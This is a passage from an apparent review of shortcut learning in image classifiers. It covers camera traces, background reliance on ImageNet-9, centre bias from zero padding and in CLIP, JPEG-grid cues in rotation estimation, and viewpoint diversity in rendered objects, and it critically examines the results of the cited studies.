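The set-up can also leave traces on both the object and the background that people can't see. Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, studied 3,090 close-ups of batch codes on the undersides of shampoo bottles. The task was to tell two manufacturers apart by tiny differences in the printing that even trained experts find hard to see. Four people took the pictures in one room under controlled light. Each used the same five phone models and photographed equal numbers of bottles from both manufacturers.

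The researchers first trained five networks to name the phone that took each picture, and accuracy ranged from 91% to nearly 100%. They then randomised hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training to rule out differences in colour settings as the explanation. Three networks still named the correct phone for more than 99% of pictures. The other two, AlexNet and VGG16, scored 76.8% and 88.3%. Both use pictures shrunk to 224 pixels across, which removes fine detail.

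Networks trained on random crops of 32 by 32 pixels still recognised the phone in 66.5% to 94.8% of cases, against 20% by chance, and could do so from many blank areas of the bottle. Networks trained on the left halves of the pictures also worked on the right halves, which suggests that the cue is not the sensor's noise pattern, because that pattern differs across the sensor. Jackson and colleagues think the cue most likely comes from the phones' own processing, such as sharpening and compression, but do not consider this proven.

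They also tested whether a network would use this cue instead of the printing. In one training set, all pictures of the first manufacturer's bottles came from an iPhone or a Samsung, and all pictures of the second's came from a Huawei or a Redmi. The test set had equal numbers of pictures of each manufacturer's bottles from every phone. A ResNet34 network trained on this set scored 50.5%, compared with 97.4% when trained on all combinations of phone and manufacturer. It assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to the first manufacturer and almost every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second.

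A third training set contained only iPhone and Samsung pictures, but of both manufacturers' bottles. On the same test, which included three phones absent from this training set, the network scored 95.7%. Unfamiliar phones therefore lowered its score very little, and the link between phone and label caused nearly all of the drop to 50.5%. The same comparison, with camera angles in place of phones, can separate a viewpoint shortcut from view overfitting.

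### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Noyan's eight-pixel experiment shows that PlantVillage backgrounds contain a cue to the label, but not whether networks trained on whole pictures use it. A conflict test, which pastes objects onto backgrounds from other classes, can show whether they do.

The standard version comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, bird and insect, to make ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and made several versions of each picture. *Mixed-Same* places the object on a background from another picture of the same class, *Mixed-Rand* uses one from a random class, and *Mixed-Next* uses one from the next class in the list. Other versions keep only the object or only the background.

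The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Mixed-Same controls for cut-and-paste errors. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained either on all of ImageNet or on the nine classes alone.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
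| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet network loses 19.9 points between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand. In the control, where the new background comes from the right class, it still loses 13.9 points, so misleading backgrounds account for only the other 6.0.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40–50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% expected by chance for nine classes. Networks trained on all of ImageNet relied on backgrounds less than those trained on only the nine classes, for unclear reasons. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more pictures hardly changed it.

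For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers also found at least one background that made a network name the background's class. This is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene would cause an error. They also report that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. They counted the pictures that the network got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, so the figure includes errors caused by the cutting and pasting.

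Newer models still show a background gap on ImageNet-9. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that a model trained on pictures and text reaches 96.96% accuracy on the original pictures, 91.01% on Mixed-Same and 79.75% on Mixed-Rand, which leaves a gap of 11.3 points between the last two. According to the paper, its model loses the least accuracy relative to the original pictures, but SigLIP, one of the two methods it is compared with, has a slightly smaller background gap of 11.1 points.

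*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a gap of only 2.4 points for a model that masks image regions before classifying. In the same paper, DINOv2, a widely used pretrained model, had a larger gap than standard networks trained on ImageNet alone. Gaps from different papers aren't directly comparable, since ResNet-50's gap was 6.0 or 14.3 points depending on its training data.

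An average can also hide large differences between classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds. Some classes lost much of their accuracy and others lost little. The pattern was broadly similar across versions, with exceptions that included a class whose accuracy fell by 80% in one version and 20% in another. The paper concludes that the effect comes mainly from the classes and the data.

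### Removing the cue

The most direct remedy is masking, which blanks out everything except the object. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) describes a version of PlantVillage that shows only the colour-corrected leaves. But a masked leaf, like a cropped animal from a camera-trap picture, still carries traces of the set-up. When Noyan trained a classifier on a single number, the amount of blur, it scored 11.7% on whole pictures and 10.0% on leaves without their backgrounds. Both scores are well above the 2.6% expected from random guessing, but the unequal class sizes make them weaker evidence than the result with eight pixels.

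The mask can become a cue, because the hole left by an object shows its size. Corner patches avoid this problem. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect by testing a network trained only on objects without backgrounds. It scored about 23% on background-only pictures, roughly twice chance.

Background replacement varies the background during training so that it no longer predicts the label. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on Mixed-Rand was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand, and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next, than one trained on the original pictures. It scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. Its accuracy on the original pictures was lower, as expected from the two-cue calculation, although cut-and-paste errors in the training pictures may have contributed to the drop.

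Molhi and colleagues tried a similar remedy on the 15-class version of PlantVillage. They first trained a network normally, then continued training it on equal shares of original pictures, leaves on black, and leaves on blurred random noise. Accuracy on the original test pictures fell only slightly, from 99.13% to 98.97%. The final network scored 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone.

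These numbers do not show how much the remedy helped, because the paper gives no leaf-only or background-only score for the network before the second stage. The leaf-only score is also less impressive than it looks, because a third of the second-stage pictures were leaves on black. The background-only score is higher than random guessing (6.7%) and always choosing the largest class (15.5%) would give, but it may not come from the background. Fixed colour thresholds were used to separate leaf from background, and these can fail on discoloured leaves, so some diseased tissue may have been counted as background. The leaf's outline was also still visible.

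The paper reports a "Background Bias Coefficient" of 0.762, which is the drop from original to background-only accuracy divided by the original accuracy. A network that ignored backgrounds and guessed at random on background-only images would score 0.93, not 1, so a value of 0.762 does not mean, as the paper claims, that 76.2% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf.

To avoid these problems, Noyan recommends identifying nuisance factors before collecting data, then either holding them constant or randomising them across classes. This worked well in the bottle study, where using two phones for both manufacturers was enough for 95.7% accuracy across all five phones.

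Adding pictures to a dataset can create a new shortcut. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, 18 of which contained only field pictures and 28 only laboratory pictures. A classifier that recognises the setting can rule out many classes without using the leaf.

### When context is worth keeping

Removing the background isn't always desirable. Xiao and colleagues note that people also use context, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. They found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better both at classifying backgrounds alone and at recognising objects on misleading backgrounds. A classifier that uses context can therefore still recognise objects when the context is wrong.

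In farming, soil colour or the density of surrounding plants may be real evidence of which weed is present. Dalal and colleagues note that their patch test cannot distinguish such evidence from accidents of data collection. Testing on images from new sessions and places can help separate the two. A grey sheet in PlantVillage has no connection with disease in a field, so there is no reason to keep it as a cue. Soil type could help a weed sprayer that stays on the same farms, as long as the link between soil and weed holds from season to season. The same cue could mislead a system meant to detect an invasive weed spreading to new soils, where a missed plant matters most.

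## Position in the frame: centred objects, planted marks and compression grids

Photographers usually put their subject in the middle of the picture. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, offer two reasons: people see fine detail only in the centre of their visual field, so they turn towards whatever interests them, and they find pictures with a central subject more pleasing. As a result, objects in image datasets also tend to be centred. Every handwritten digit in MNIST has a black margin around it. In MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object, the objects cluster in the middle and rarely appear at the edges.

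A central position is not a shortcut if it is equally common for every class. But a classifier trained on few objects near the edge of the frame may fail on objects there. This resembles view overfitting, except that the object's position is unfamiliar instead of the camera angle.

Position becomes a shortcut when it differs between classes, as it did for the stars and moons. Ordinary photographs contain weaker links between position and class. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) note in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that sofas tend to be near the bottom of a picture and the sky at the top.

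### How networks pick up position

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so moving an object shifts the filters' responses without changing them. Many networks then keep only the average or maximum of each filter's responses. This discards their location, so in theory such a network cannot use position.

The theory fails at the edge of the picture. A filter centred on an outermost pixel extends beyond the picture, and most networks fill the missing places with zeros, which is called zero padding. Kayhan and van Gemert counted how often each pixel then falls under the filter. With a single row of pixels and a filter five pixels wide, a pixel in the middle falls under the filter five times, once under each weight. The second pixel from the end falls under it four times, and the last pixel three times. The filter's two right-hand weights never reach the leftmost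 pixel, and its two left-hand weights never reach the rightmost.

This asymmetry is enough to detect position. Suppose a 5 by 5 filter has only one nonzero weight, in its bottom-right corner. A bright pixel then causes a response two places up and two to the left of itself. If the pixel is in the top-left corner of the picture, the response falls outside the picture and is lost, so the maximum over the whole picture is zero. If the pixel is in the bottom-right corner, the response remains and the maximum is positive. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter to tell whether a patch was in the top-left or the bottom-right corner, and it made no errors.

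Stacking many layers carries the effect inwards. In another experiment, the researchers put small ImageNet pictures in one of two corners of a black square, then surrounded the square with wider and wider black borders. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart when the border was 128 pixels wide. That is more than the distance from the centre of a standard 224-pixel picture to its edge, which is 112 pixels.

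These networks learned position because they were trained to predict it. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether ordinary ImageNet classifiers also encode position. They froze each network and trained one small layer, without padding, to turn the network's internal features into the same map for every picture, one that brightens steadily from left to right. The rank correlation between the predicted map and the correct one was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the layer had only the raw pixels. The correlations were just as high for all-black pictures, so the position information did not come from the pictures' content.

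In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) removed the padding from VGG16, and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Removing padding from a trained network also disturbs its other features, so the small networks they trained separately with each type of padding give a cleaner comparison. In those networks, the correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding (which fills the missing places from the opposite edge) and 0.20 with no padding. Like a background-only test, this experiment shows that position information is available, but not that a classifier uses it.

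Vision transformers receive position information directly. They cut the picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. They usually add a position encoding to each token, which is another list of numbers that depends only on the patch's place in the picture. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. Many transformers also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them. The classifier uses only this token, which can draw more on the middle of the picture than on the edges, unlike an average that weights all patches equally.

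### Centre bias in CLIP

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether CLIP models recognise objects less well away from the centre of a picture. These models classify a picture by choosing the best match from several descriptions. The researchers measured *centre bias*, defined as accuracy with the object in the centre minus accuracy with the object elsewhere, on two sets of pictures.

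The first set, GRID, uses 3,000 small pictures of clothes, food, animals and vehicles. Each is pasted twice onto a textured canvas divided into a grid of k by k cells, once in the central cell and once at a random place in the outer ring. The object and its size stay the same, so only the position differs.

The second set is 418 photographs from the existing What'sUp dataset. Each shows a household object on, under, or to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. The researchers counted the 105 "on" pictures as central and the other 313 as off-centre. The household object's average distance from the centre was 6% of the picture's diagonal in the "on" pictures and 19–27% in the others. For each picture, the model chose from four descriptions: the household object alone, the furniture alone, both together (the correct answer) and an unrelated distractor.

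The table shows accuracy for six of the 17 models. The GRID results are averages for the smallest objects in a 7 by 7 grid. In the model names, B and L are two sizes of network. The number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels, and a number in brackets is the width of the input picture.

| Model | What'sUp, centre | What'sUp, off-centre | GRID, centre | GRID, outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
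| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 17.2% | 15.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| SigLIP (512) | 97.1% | 69.6% | – | – |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14 (336) | 89.5% | 33.5% | – | – |

All 17 models did worse on the off-centre photographs, by 17.5 to 56.0 points. Eight of them scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers, so they must have been biased towards a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly chooses "a pot and a chair" when the pot is in the middle, but "a chair" when it is off to the side.

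On GRID, where only the position changes, the gap was 2 to 4.5 points, so position alone may explain only a small part of the What'sUp gap. The two groups of What'sUp photographs also differ in other ways. A pot on a chair is a different scene from a pot on the floor beside it, and an object under a table may be in shadow or partly hidden. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that size and context vary in What'sUp. Leaving out the "under" pictures changed the gaps by only a few points, but the remaining pictures still compare objects on the floor with objects on a table.

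GRID may also underestimate the effect, because each picture contains only one object. What'sUp pictures show a large piece of furniture with a smaller object, and a model may favour the central object only when there is more than one in the picture. Putting two objects on each GRID canvas and swapping their places would test this.

### What happens at the class token

To find out where the off-centre object is lost, Chew and colleagues used SpLiCE, a method that describes a model's summary of a picture as a mixture of words. Let **x** be the list of numbers with which CLIP represents the picture, and let the columns of the matrix **C** be its representations of many words. SpLiCE looks for weights **w**, none of them negative, that minimise

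‖**Cw** − **x**‖² + 2λ‖**w**‖₁

The first term measures how badly the mixture of words matches the picture. The second penalises the total weight, which keeps the number of words small, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a picture of a dog in the centre of a table, "table" had a weight of 0.121 and "dog" 0.034. When the dog was near the edge, "table" rose to 0.145 and "dog" disappeared from the top words.

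The researchers then looked at the attention weights in the last layer. In their example, the class token drew mainly on the table in the middle, while some patch tokens drew on a bottle and a socket farther out. They conclude that the network has the information about off-centre objects but loses it when it combines the patches. Their evidence is a handful of illustrated cases. The class token cannot be the only cause, since they also find centre bias in models without one.

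One of their two remedies changes the last layer without further training. Let A₀ⱼ be the share of attention that the class token gives to token j, where token 0 is the class token itself and tokens 1 to N are the patches. *Attention redistribution* sets A₀₀ to zero and divides the other shares by their sum:

Ã₀ⱼ = A₀ⱼ / (A₀₁ + … + A₀N), for j = 1, …, N

For example, suppose the class token gives 60% of its attention to itself, 30% to patches showing a table and 10% to patches showing a bottle. After the change, the table gets 75% and the bottle 25%. The formula replaces what the class token had gathered in earlier layers with fresh information from all the patches. It does not shift attention from the centre to the edge, because the ratio of table to bottle is still three to one.

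This explains why the remedy helps with central objects too. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy on What'sUp rose from 31.9% to 49.2% for off-centre objects and from 62.9% to 76.2% for central ones, so the gap narrowed only from 31.0 to 27.0 points. The four models tested gained an average of 8.9 points on off-centre objects, but OpenAI's larger model gained only 0.6. On GRID, average accuracy rose by about half a point in both positions, and the gap stayed at 3.4 points.

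The other remedy, *visual prompting*, uses a separate detector to find objects and draws red boxes around them. On What'sUp, it raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across the 17 models. EVA02 ViT-L/14 (336) improved from 33.5% to 73.5%, but OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 31.9% to 21.8%, and three other models also got worse. On GRID, off-centre accuracy fell for all four models tested, and the average gap widened from 3.5 to 4.8 points. The detector may have missed some of the tiny objects, or the red lines may have covered part of them.

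Centre bias is a preference for a location that does not predict the class, so it is not a shortcut, although the training data may have caused it. CLIP models learn from captions, which usually name the main subject, and that subject is usually in the middle of the picture. A model could therefore do well by describing mainly the centre. Chew and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest preventing the bias with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training pictures).

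### Objects at the edge of the picture

Szabó and Horváth tested the effect of training position more directly. They pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to outline and name the digits. Some networks were trained only on digits near the centre and others only on digits near the edge. Both groups were trained on all ten digits, so a digit's position did not help predict its label.

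The networks trained on digits at the edge also performed well on central digits, where their average loss was about 1.9 times as high as at the edge. For networks trained on central digits, moving the digits to the edge increased the loss more than 16,000-fold, although every digit was still completely inside the picture. The researchers suspect that zero padding is largely responsible. Only networks trained at the edge have to recognise objects next to the zeros during training.

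They also moved the objects in 100 ImageNet pictures to the edge by hand. Each shift was periodic, so whatever left the picture on one side came back on the other. Standard pretrained networks that scored 71–75% on the ordinary ImageNet test scored only 3–7% on these pictures. Small shifts also created an artificial seam but had little effect, so the seam alone does not explain the drop. However, the sample is small and covers only ten classes.

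In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested object detectors by dividing each picture into a small central rectangle and four rings, then calculating average precision separately for the objects centred in each zone. Every detector they tested did worse at the edge. GFocal, a widely used detector, scored 43.8% in the central rectangle and 31.1% in the outermost ring on MS-COCO. The gap remained when they compared objects of similar size.

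To isolate the effect of position, the researchers cut out 14,976 objects from test photographs, scaled them to the same size and placed them on a black canvas in a 3 by 3 grid. Objects in the central cell were no longer easier to detect, and in some cases they were the hardest. Objects cut from the middle of their original photographs were easier to detect than those cut from the edge, wherever on the canvas they were placed. The researchers conclude that central and border objects look different in ways that people do not notice. However, the frame probably cuts off more of the objects near the edge, and people can easily see that difference.

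Zheng and colleagues' result and the 100-picture experiment could both be right, although Zheng and colleagues say they conflict. In the 100-picture experiment, accuracy fell abruptly only when the object was close to the boundary. An object in an outer cell of a 3 by 3 grid may still have a black margin around it, depending on its size. The training also differed. Detectors learn from scenes with several objects in different places, while ImageNet classifiers learn from pictures with one label.

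The amount of training near the edge matters for detectors too. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of positive training examples in the border zone, the gap between centre and edge widened. When they did the same in the central zone, the detector became better at the edge than in the middle. Detectors therefore do worse at the edge partly because they get too little training on border objects, which is again closer to view overfitting than to a shortcut.

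### Marks in a different place for each class

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, made position predict the label, which it has not done in the tests so far. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training picture in four datasets of small images, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The square looked the same in every picture, but its position depended on the class. They then tested each network on pictures with the same squares and on pictures without any.

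Accuracy was almost perfect with the squares and much lower without them. The drop was largest for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks, with fully connected networks in between. The networks relied more on the squares when trained with higher learning rates, which make each parameter update larger.

This ranking fits how the networks handle position. Transformers receive the position of every patch, and fully connected networks have a separate weight for every pixel, whereas convolutional networks must infer position from the padding. But the drop in accuracy also depends on how well each network learns the objects. Small transformers often do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets even without a planted cue, so they have weaker object features to use when the square is missing. Training each network on unmarked pictures as well would show how much of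 the difference this explains.

In a later version of the work, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) report that transformers without position encodings almost entirely ignored the objects when a shortcut was present. This is surprising for a position cue, because these networks have no direct information about where a patch lies. However, the researchers also planted brightness cues, which such networks can easily use, and these may explain the result.

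Removing the square also makes the test pictures unfamiliar, because every training picture had one. A conflict test would instead move the square to another class's position. Kayhan and van Gemert designed a dataset this way. One class has a red shape to the left of a green one, and the other class has the colours reversed. In the training pictures, the first class is always at the top and the second at the bottom. One test set keeps this arrangement, and the other has the same pictures with the positions swapped. A network that ignores position would score the same on both.

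### Reading the angle from a compression grid

Some cues about how a picture lies in its frame are invisible. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, found one in networks that estimate how far a photograph has been turned from upright. Researchers make training pictures for this task by rotating upright photographs by random angles, then cropping them to a rectangle to remove the black corners left by the rotation, which would reveal the angle.

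The crop does not remove traces of JPEG compression. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leave a faint grid. Rotating the picture turns the grid by the same angle, so the grid predicts the label whatever the picture shows. Because a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, angles that differ by a multiple of 90 degrees, such as 20 and 110, produce the same grid.

Woehrer trained networks on MS-COCO photographs in this way, then re-saved the finished test pictures as high-quality JPEGs. This makes little visible difference, but it adds a new grid parallel to the edges of the picture. For one network, the average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees, and about three quarters of its answers were within 2 degrees of a multiple of 90. One would expect these answers from a network that relies on the new grid.

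A test with random noise confirmed that the network used the grid. Woehrer saved noise images as JPEGs, rotated and cropped them, and recorded how often the network's answer was within 5 degrees of the grid's angle, ignoring quarter turns. Random guesses would be that close 11.1% of the time. Noise has no upright direction, so a higher rate must come from traces of the processing. Lower JPEG quality leaves a stronger grid.

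| Noise pictures | Answers within 5 degrees of the grid |
|---|---|
| No JPEG grid | 12.9% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 42.1% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 78.1% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 96.1% |

The probe has the same weakness as a background-only test, because a network might use the grid only when there is nothing else in the picture. Woehrer therefore took real photographs, blurred away the original grid and added a new one turned 20 degrees from the content. The two networks he tested gave answers that matched the new grid for 97% of the pictures, but they still chose the correct quarter turn for about 90%. The content determined the rough orientation, and the grid determined the exact angle.

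Whether a network learned the shortcut depended on how it output the angle. Some networks treated each degree as a class, while others predicted a few continuous numbers, such as the angle's sine and cosine. With ConvNeXt V2 Base as the underlying network, the error rose from 3.13 to 23.45 degrees for one version with classes, but only from 4.45 to 4.86 degrees for the version with sine and cosine. Anyone choosing between these two by a test with the original grids would therefore have picked the worse model. Woehrer suggests that one-degree classes reward any cue that makes the answer more exact, whereas the continuous versions gain little from more precision once they are within a degree or two.

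Networks relied more on the compression grid when they were trained on more data. Those that relied heavily on it had trained on about 83,000 pictures or more. Networks trained on a different dataset of only 1,474 pictures, also JPEGs, lost little accuracy when Woehrer saved the test pictures again. A weaker grid in the small dataset is unlikely to explain the difference, because strengthening it did not change the results for the two networks he retrained.

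The remedy was to re-save every training picture at a random JPEG quality after rotating it, and to vary how the rotated pixels were calculated. Re-saving adds an upright grid that is the same at every angle, so it does not help to predict the label. Among the networks trained successfully this way, apart from those that predicted the angle as a single number, at most 6% of answers matched a grid set at the wrong angle. The ConvNeXt network with classes had an error of 3.52 degrees on re-saved pictures, slightly worse than its earlier 3.13 on pictures with the original grid but far better than 23.45.

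### What shifts and crops can fix

Randomly shifting pictures during training addresses the shortage of examples with objects at the edge. Szabó and Horváth point out that engineers usually shift pictures by only a few pixels. The two researchers retrained three ImageNet networks with periodic shifts of up to a quarter of the picture's width and height. Accuracy on the 100 pictures with objects at the edge rose from 3–7% to 61–66%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 4 to 6 points. Some of that drop may come from the shifts themselves, which can cut an object in half.

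The same approach, retraining on shifted pictures, worked for a detector on MS-COCO. Its mean average precision rose from 15.6% to 28.4% on pictures in which a randomly chosen object had been moved to the edge, and fell from 33.6% to 31.7% on ordinary pictures.

Replacing zero padding with circular padding appeared to do even better. The three networks scored 65–68% on objects at the edge and lost less than one point on ordinary pictures. But the test favours this method because it uses periodic shifts, which change very little for a network that treats the left edge as adjoining the right. The test does not cover real photographs of objects at the edge, where the opposite side shows something unrelated.

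Leaving out padding can also make a classifier less accurate. Islam and colleagues placed small CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions in a 13 by 13 grid on a white canvas. A ResNet-18 with zero padding classified 79.7% of them correctly, while one without padding classified only 24.9% correctly.

Shifts can also weaken a positional shortcut if they are large enough to make the classes' positions overlap. If stars and moons are in opposite corners, a shift of a few pixels would leave the cue intact. A planted mark is harder to remove because it moves with the object. If a white square is always above one digit and to the left of another, no shift changes that relation. A random crop removes the cue only when it leaves out the square.

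Shifting a camera-trap picture also moves the background with the object, so the hillside still predicts the coyote. Cropping did not remove the phones' traces from the pictures of shampoo bottles. Neither shifting nor cropping changes the angle of a JPEG grid. Disrupting these cues requires a change that acts on them directly, such as replacing the background or compressing the image again.

Shifted pictures also differ slightly from photographs with the subject at the edge, because a central object stays complete and in focus when moved, while real border objects may be cut off or blurred. To train for such objects, Zheng and colleagues leave the photographs unchanged and either give border objects more weight in the loss function or let more training examples count as positive near the edge. They report that this reduces the difference between zones. Both methods require a dataset with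 the objects' positions marked, which most classification datasets lack.

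## Rendered objects: what happens when the range of camera angles is widened

Shifting or cropping a photograph changes where the object lies in the frame but can't show its other sides. A classifier trained on cups seen only from above needs new pictures, and photographing thousands of objects from many angles takes a long time. Renderers, the programs that draw images for games and animated films, can show a 3D model from any camera position. They also let researchers change the viewpoint while keeping the objects, the backgrounds and the number of pictures the same, which is rarely possible with camera traps or plant photographs.

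### Four ranges of camera angle

Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, rendered 1,544 objects from 32 categories in four virtual scenes. They made four training sets of about 185,000 images each, which differed in where the camera could be. They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each set to classify the objects by category.

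Two angles, θ and φ, set the camera's direction from the object. Judging by their ranges, θ runs around the object and φ runs from straight above to straight below. The share of all directions that a range covers is then

(θ₂ − θ₁)/360° × (cos φ₁ − cos φ₂)/2

For the extra-restricted set, this gives 108/360 × (cos 72° − cos 144°)/2 = 0.30 × 0.56, or about 17%. The table's last column shows accuracy on a shared test set of about 61,000 pictures, taken from views absent from the three narrower training sets.

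| Training set | θ | φ | Share of directions | Accuracy on shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 180° | 90° | One direction | 15.6% |
| Extra-restricted | 252–360° | 72–144° | 17% | 28.9% |
| Restricted | 144–360° | 36–144° | 49% | 62.2% |
| Full | 0–360° | 0–180° | 100% | 90.3% |

The fixed-view network scored 99.3% on new pictures from its own range of views, and the full-range network scored 93.0% on new pictures from its own range. An in-distribution (ID) test would therefore have ranked the fixed-view network higher, even though it got about five out of six pictures from new angles wrong.

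The full-range network trained on views from all directions, so its 90.3% is a control rather than a true out-of-distribution (OOD) score. It shows that the objects are recognisable in the shared test pictures, which means the narrower networks did not fail just because the objects look ambiguous from those angles.

### Why a background shortcut cannot explain the drop

Luo and Müller rendered each object equally often in every scene, so the scene could not predict the category. Within each training set, they also used the same camera range for all objects, so the viewpoint could not predict the category either. The drop on new angles is therefore view overfitting, which the camera-trap studies could not separate from a background shortcut.

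The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the test pictures seem to show objects that all appeared in training. With 30 images per object in each of four scenes, 1,544 objects give 185,280 images, which matches the size of a training set. The experiment therefore measures how well a network recognises familiar objects from new angles, which may be easier than recognising new cups or chairs.

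In the fixed set, the 30 pictures of an object in one scene differ only by a small random offset of the camera. The ID test pictures are therefore almost copies of training pictures, so the score of 99.3% is unsurprising. The fixed set also contains only about 6,200 clearly different pictures. Widening the range of angles increased the variety of pictures as well as the coverage of views, without changing the number of files. Testing a fixed-view set with many more objects would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

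The 13-point difference between the fixed-pose and extra-restricted networks could reflect where the training views were as well as how widely they were spread. The extra-restricted range lies inside the restricted one, which lies inside the full one, but the fixed pose is outside the extra-restricted range. The unseen views begin right at the edge of the extra-restricted range, while the nearest one is 36 degrees from the fixed pose. Only one network was trained per set, so there is no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. This matters for the smaller differences, but hardly for the gap between 15.6% and 90.3%.

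### Blurred and noisy pictures

Luo and Müller also tested whether varied views make a network more robust to poor image quality. They took 640 pictures from each test set and applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at several levels of severity. The table compares their results at the mildest level with those on clean pictures.

| Network and test views | Clean | Mild corruption |
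|---|---|---|
| Fixed, own views | 99.3% | 62.7% |
| Full, own views | 93.0% | 37.1% |
| Fixed, shared test | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| Full, shared test | 90.3% | 34.4% |

These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that varied views greatly improve robustness to corruption. When each network was tested on its own views, corruption lowered the full-range network's score by 55.9 points and the fixed-view network's by 36.6. On the shared test, the full-range network led by 74.7 points on clean pictures but only 26.8 on corrupted ones.

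The results do support the narrower conclusion that the full-range network is better at angles missing from the fixed-view network's training, even when the pictures are slightly corrupted. If the camera will never move, the fixed-view network may be the better choice. But the networks' results on their own views can't be compared fairly, because the two were tested on different pictures. The fixed-view network had to recognise near-copies of its training pictures, while the full-range network had to recognise objects from every side. Testing both on corrupted pictures from the fixed pose would show which one handles them better.

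### Between and beyond the training views

In *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) measured how accuracy changes with distance from the training views, which an average over all new views doesn't show. They used 10,000 computer-generated paperclips, each a bent wire with eight corner points. Thin wire blocks little of itself from view as it turns, so nearly all the change between views comes from geometry.

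Each paperclip was a class of its own. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of the paperclips turned by set angles about the vertical axis, then tested it on turns about all three axes. Every paperclip had the same training views, so the view could not predict the label. The researchers compared the results with three theories of recognition:

- **2D matching** compares a picture with the most similar training view. It should work near any training view, whichever way the object turns.
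- **Linear combination** mixes training views to form new ones. It should work for turns about the axis used in training.
- **Full 3D recognition** reconstructs the object's shape from a few views. It should work from every angle.

With one or two training views, the network behaved as if it were matching 2D images, with accuracy peaking at each training view and falling on either side. With three or more evenly spaced views, it was much more accurate between them than separate peaks would explain, so it was not doing only 2D matching. But even with 12 views, it failed when the paperclips turned about a new axis, which rules out full 3D recognition.

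Linear combination fits better, although not completely. If perspective is ignored, a corner of the wire at sideways position x and depth z appears at x cos α + z sin α after a turn of α. Two views therefore contain enough information for any other view about the same axis. For instance, a corner's sideways position at 90 degrees equals its position at 30 degrees minus its position at −30 degrees:

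(x cos 30° + z sin 30°) − (x cos 30° − z sin 30°) = 2z sin 30° = z

A network that combined views in this way could recognise a paperclip at 90 degrees after seeing it at ±30 degrees, but the networks tested failed outside the training range even when trained on up to 21 views between −30 and 30 degrees. They evidently handle views between familiar ones better than views beyond them. In another test, with training views at −15 and 15 degrees, the network did better at 0 degrees than at 30, although both are 15 degrees from the nearest training view.

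Widening the range helped, especially with many classes. For networks trained at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, accuracy on views of the far side of the object rose sharply as the number of paperclip classes grew from 10 to 10,000. Siddiqui and colleagues think the networks apply what they learn about rotation in one class to other classes. But more classes also meant more training pictures, which may explain part of the gain.

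The same overall pattern appeared with untextured models of real chairs, with random landscapes behind the paperclips and with other types of network. For training data, pictures taken from angles spread around the object are therefore more useful than extra pictures from a narrow range.

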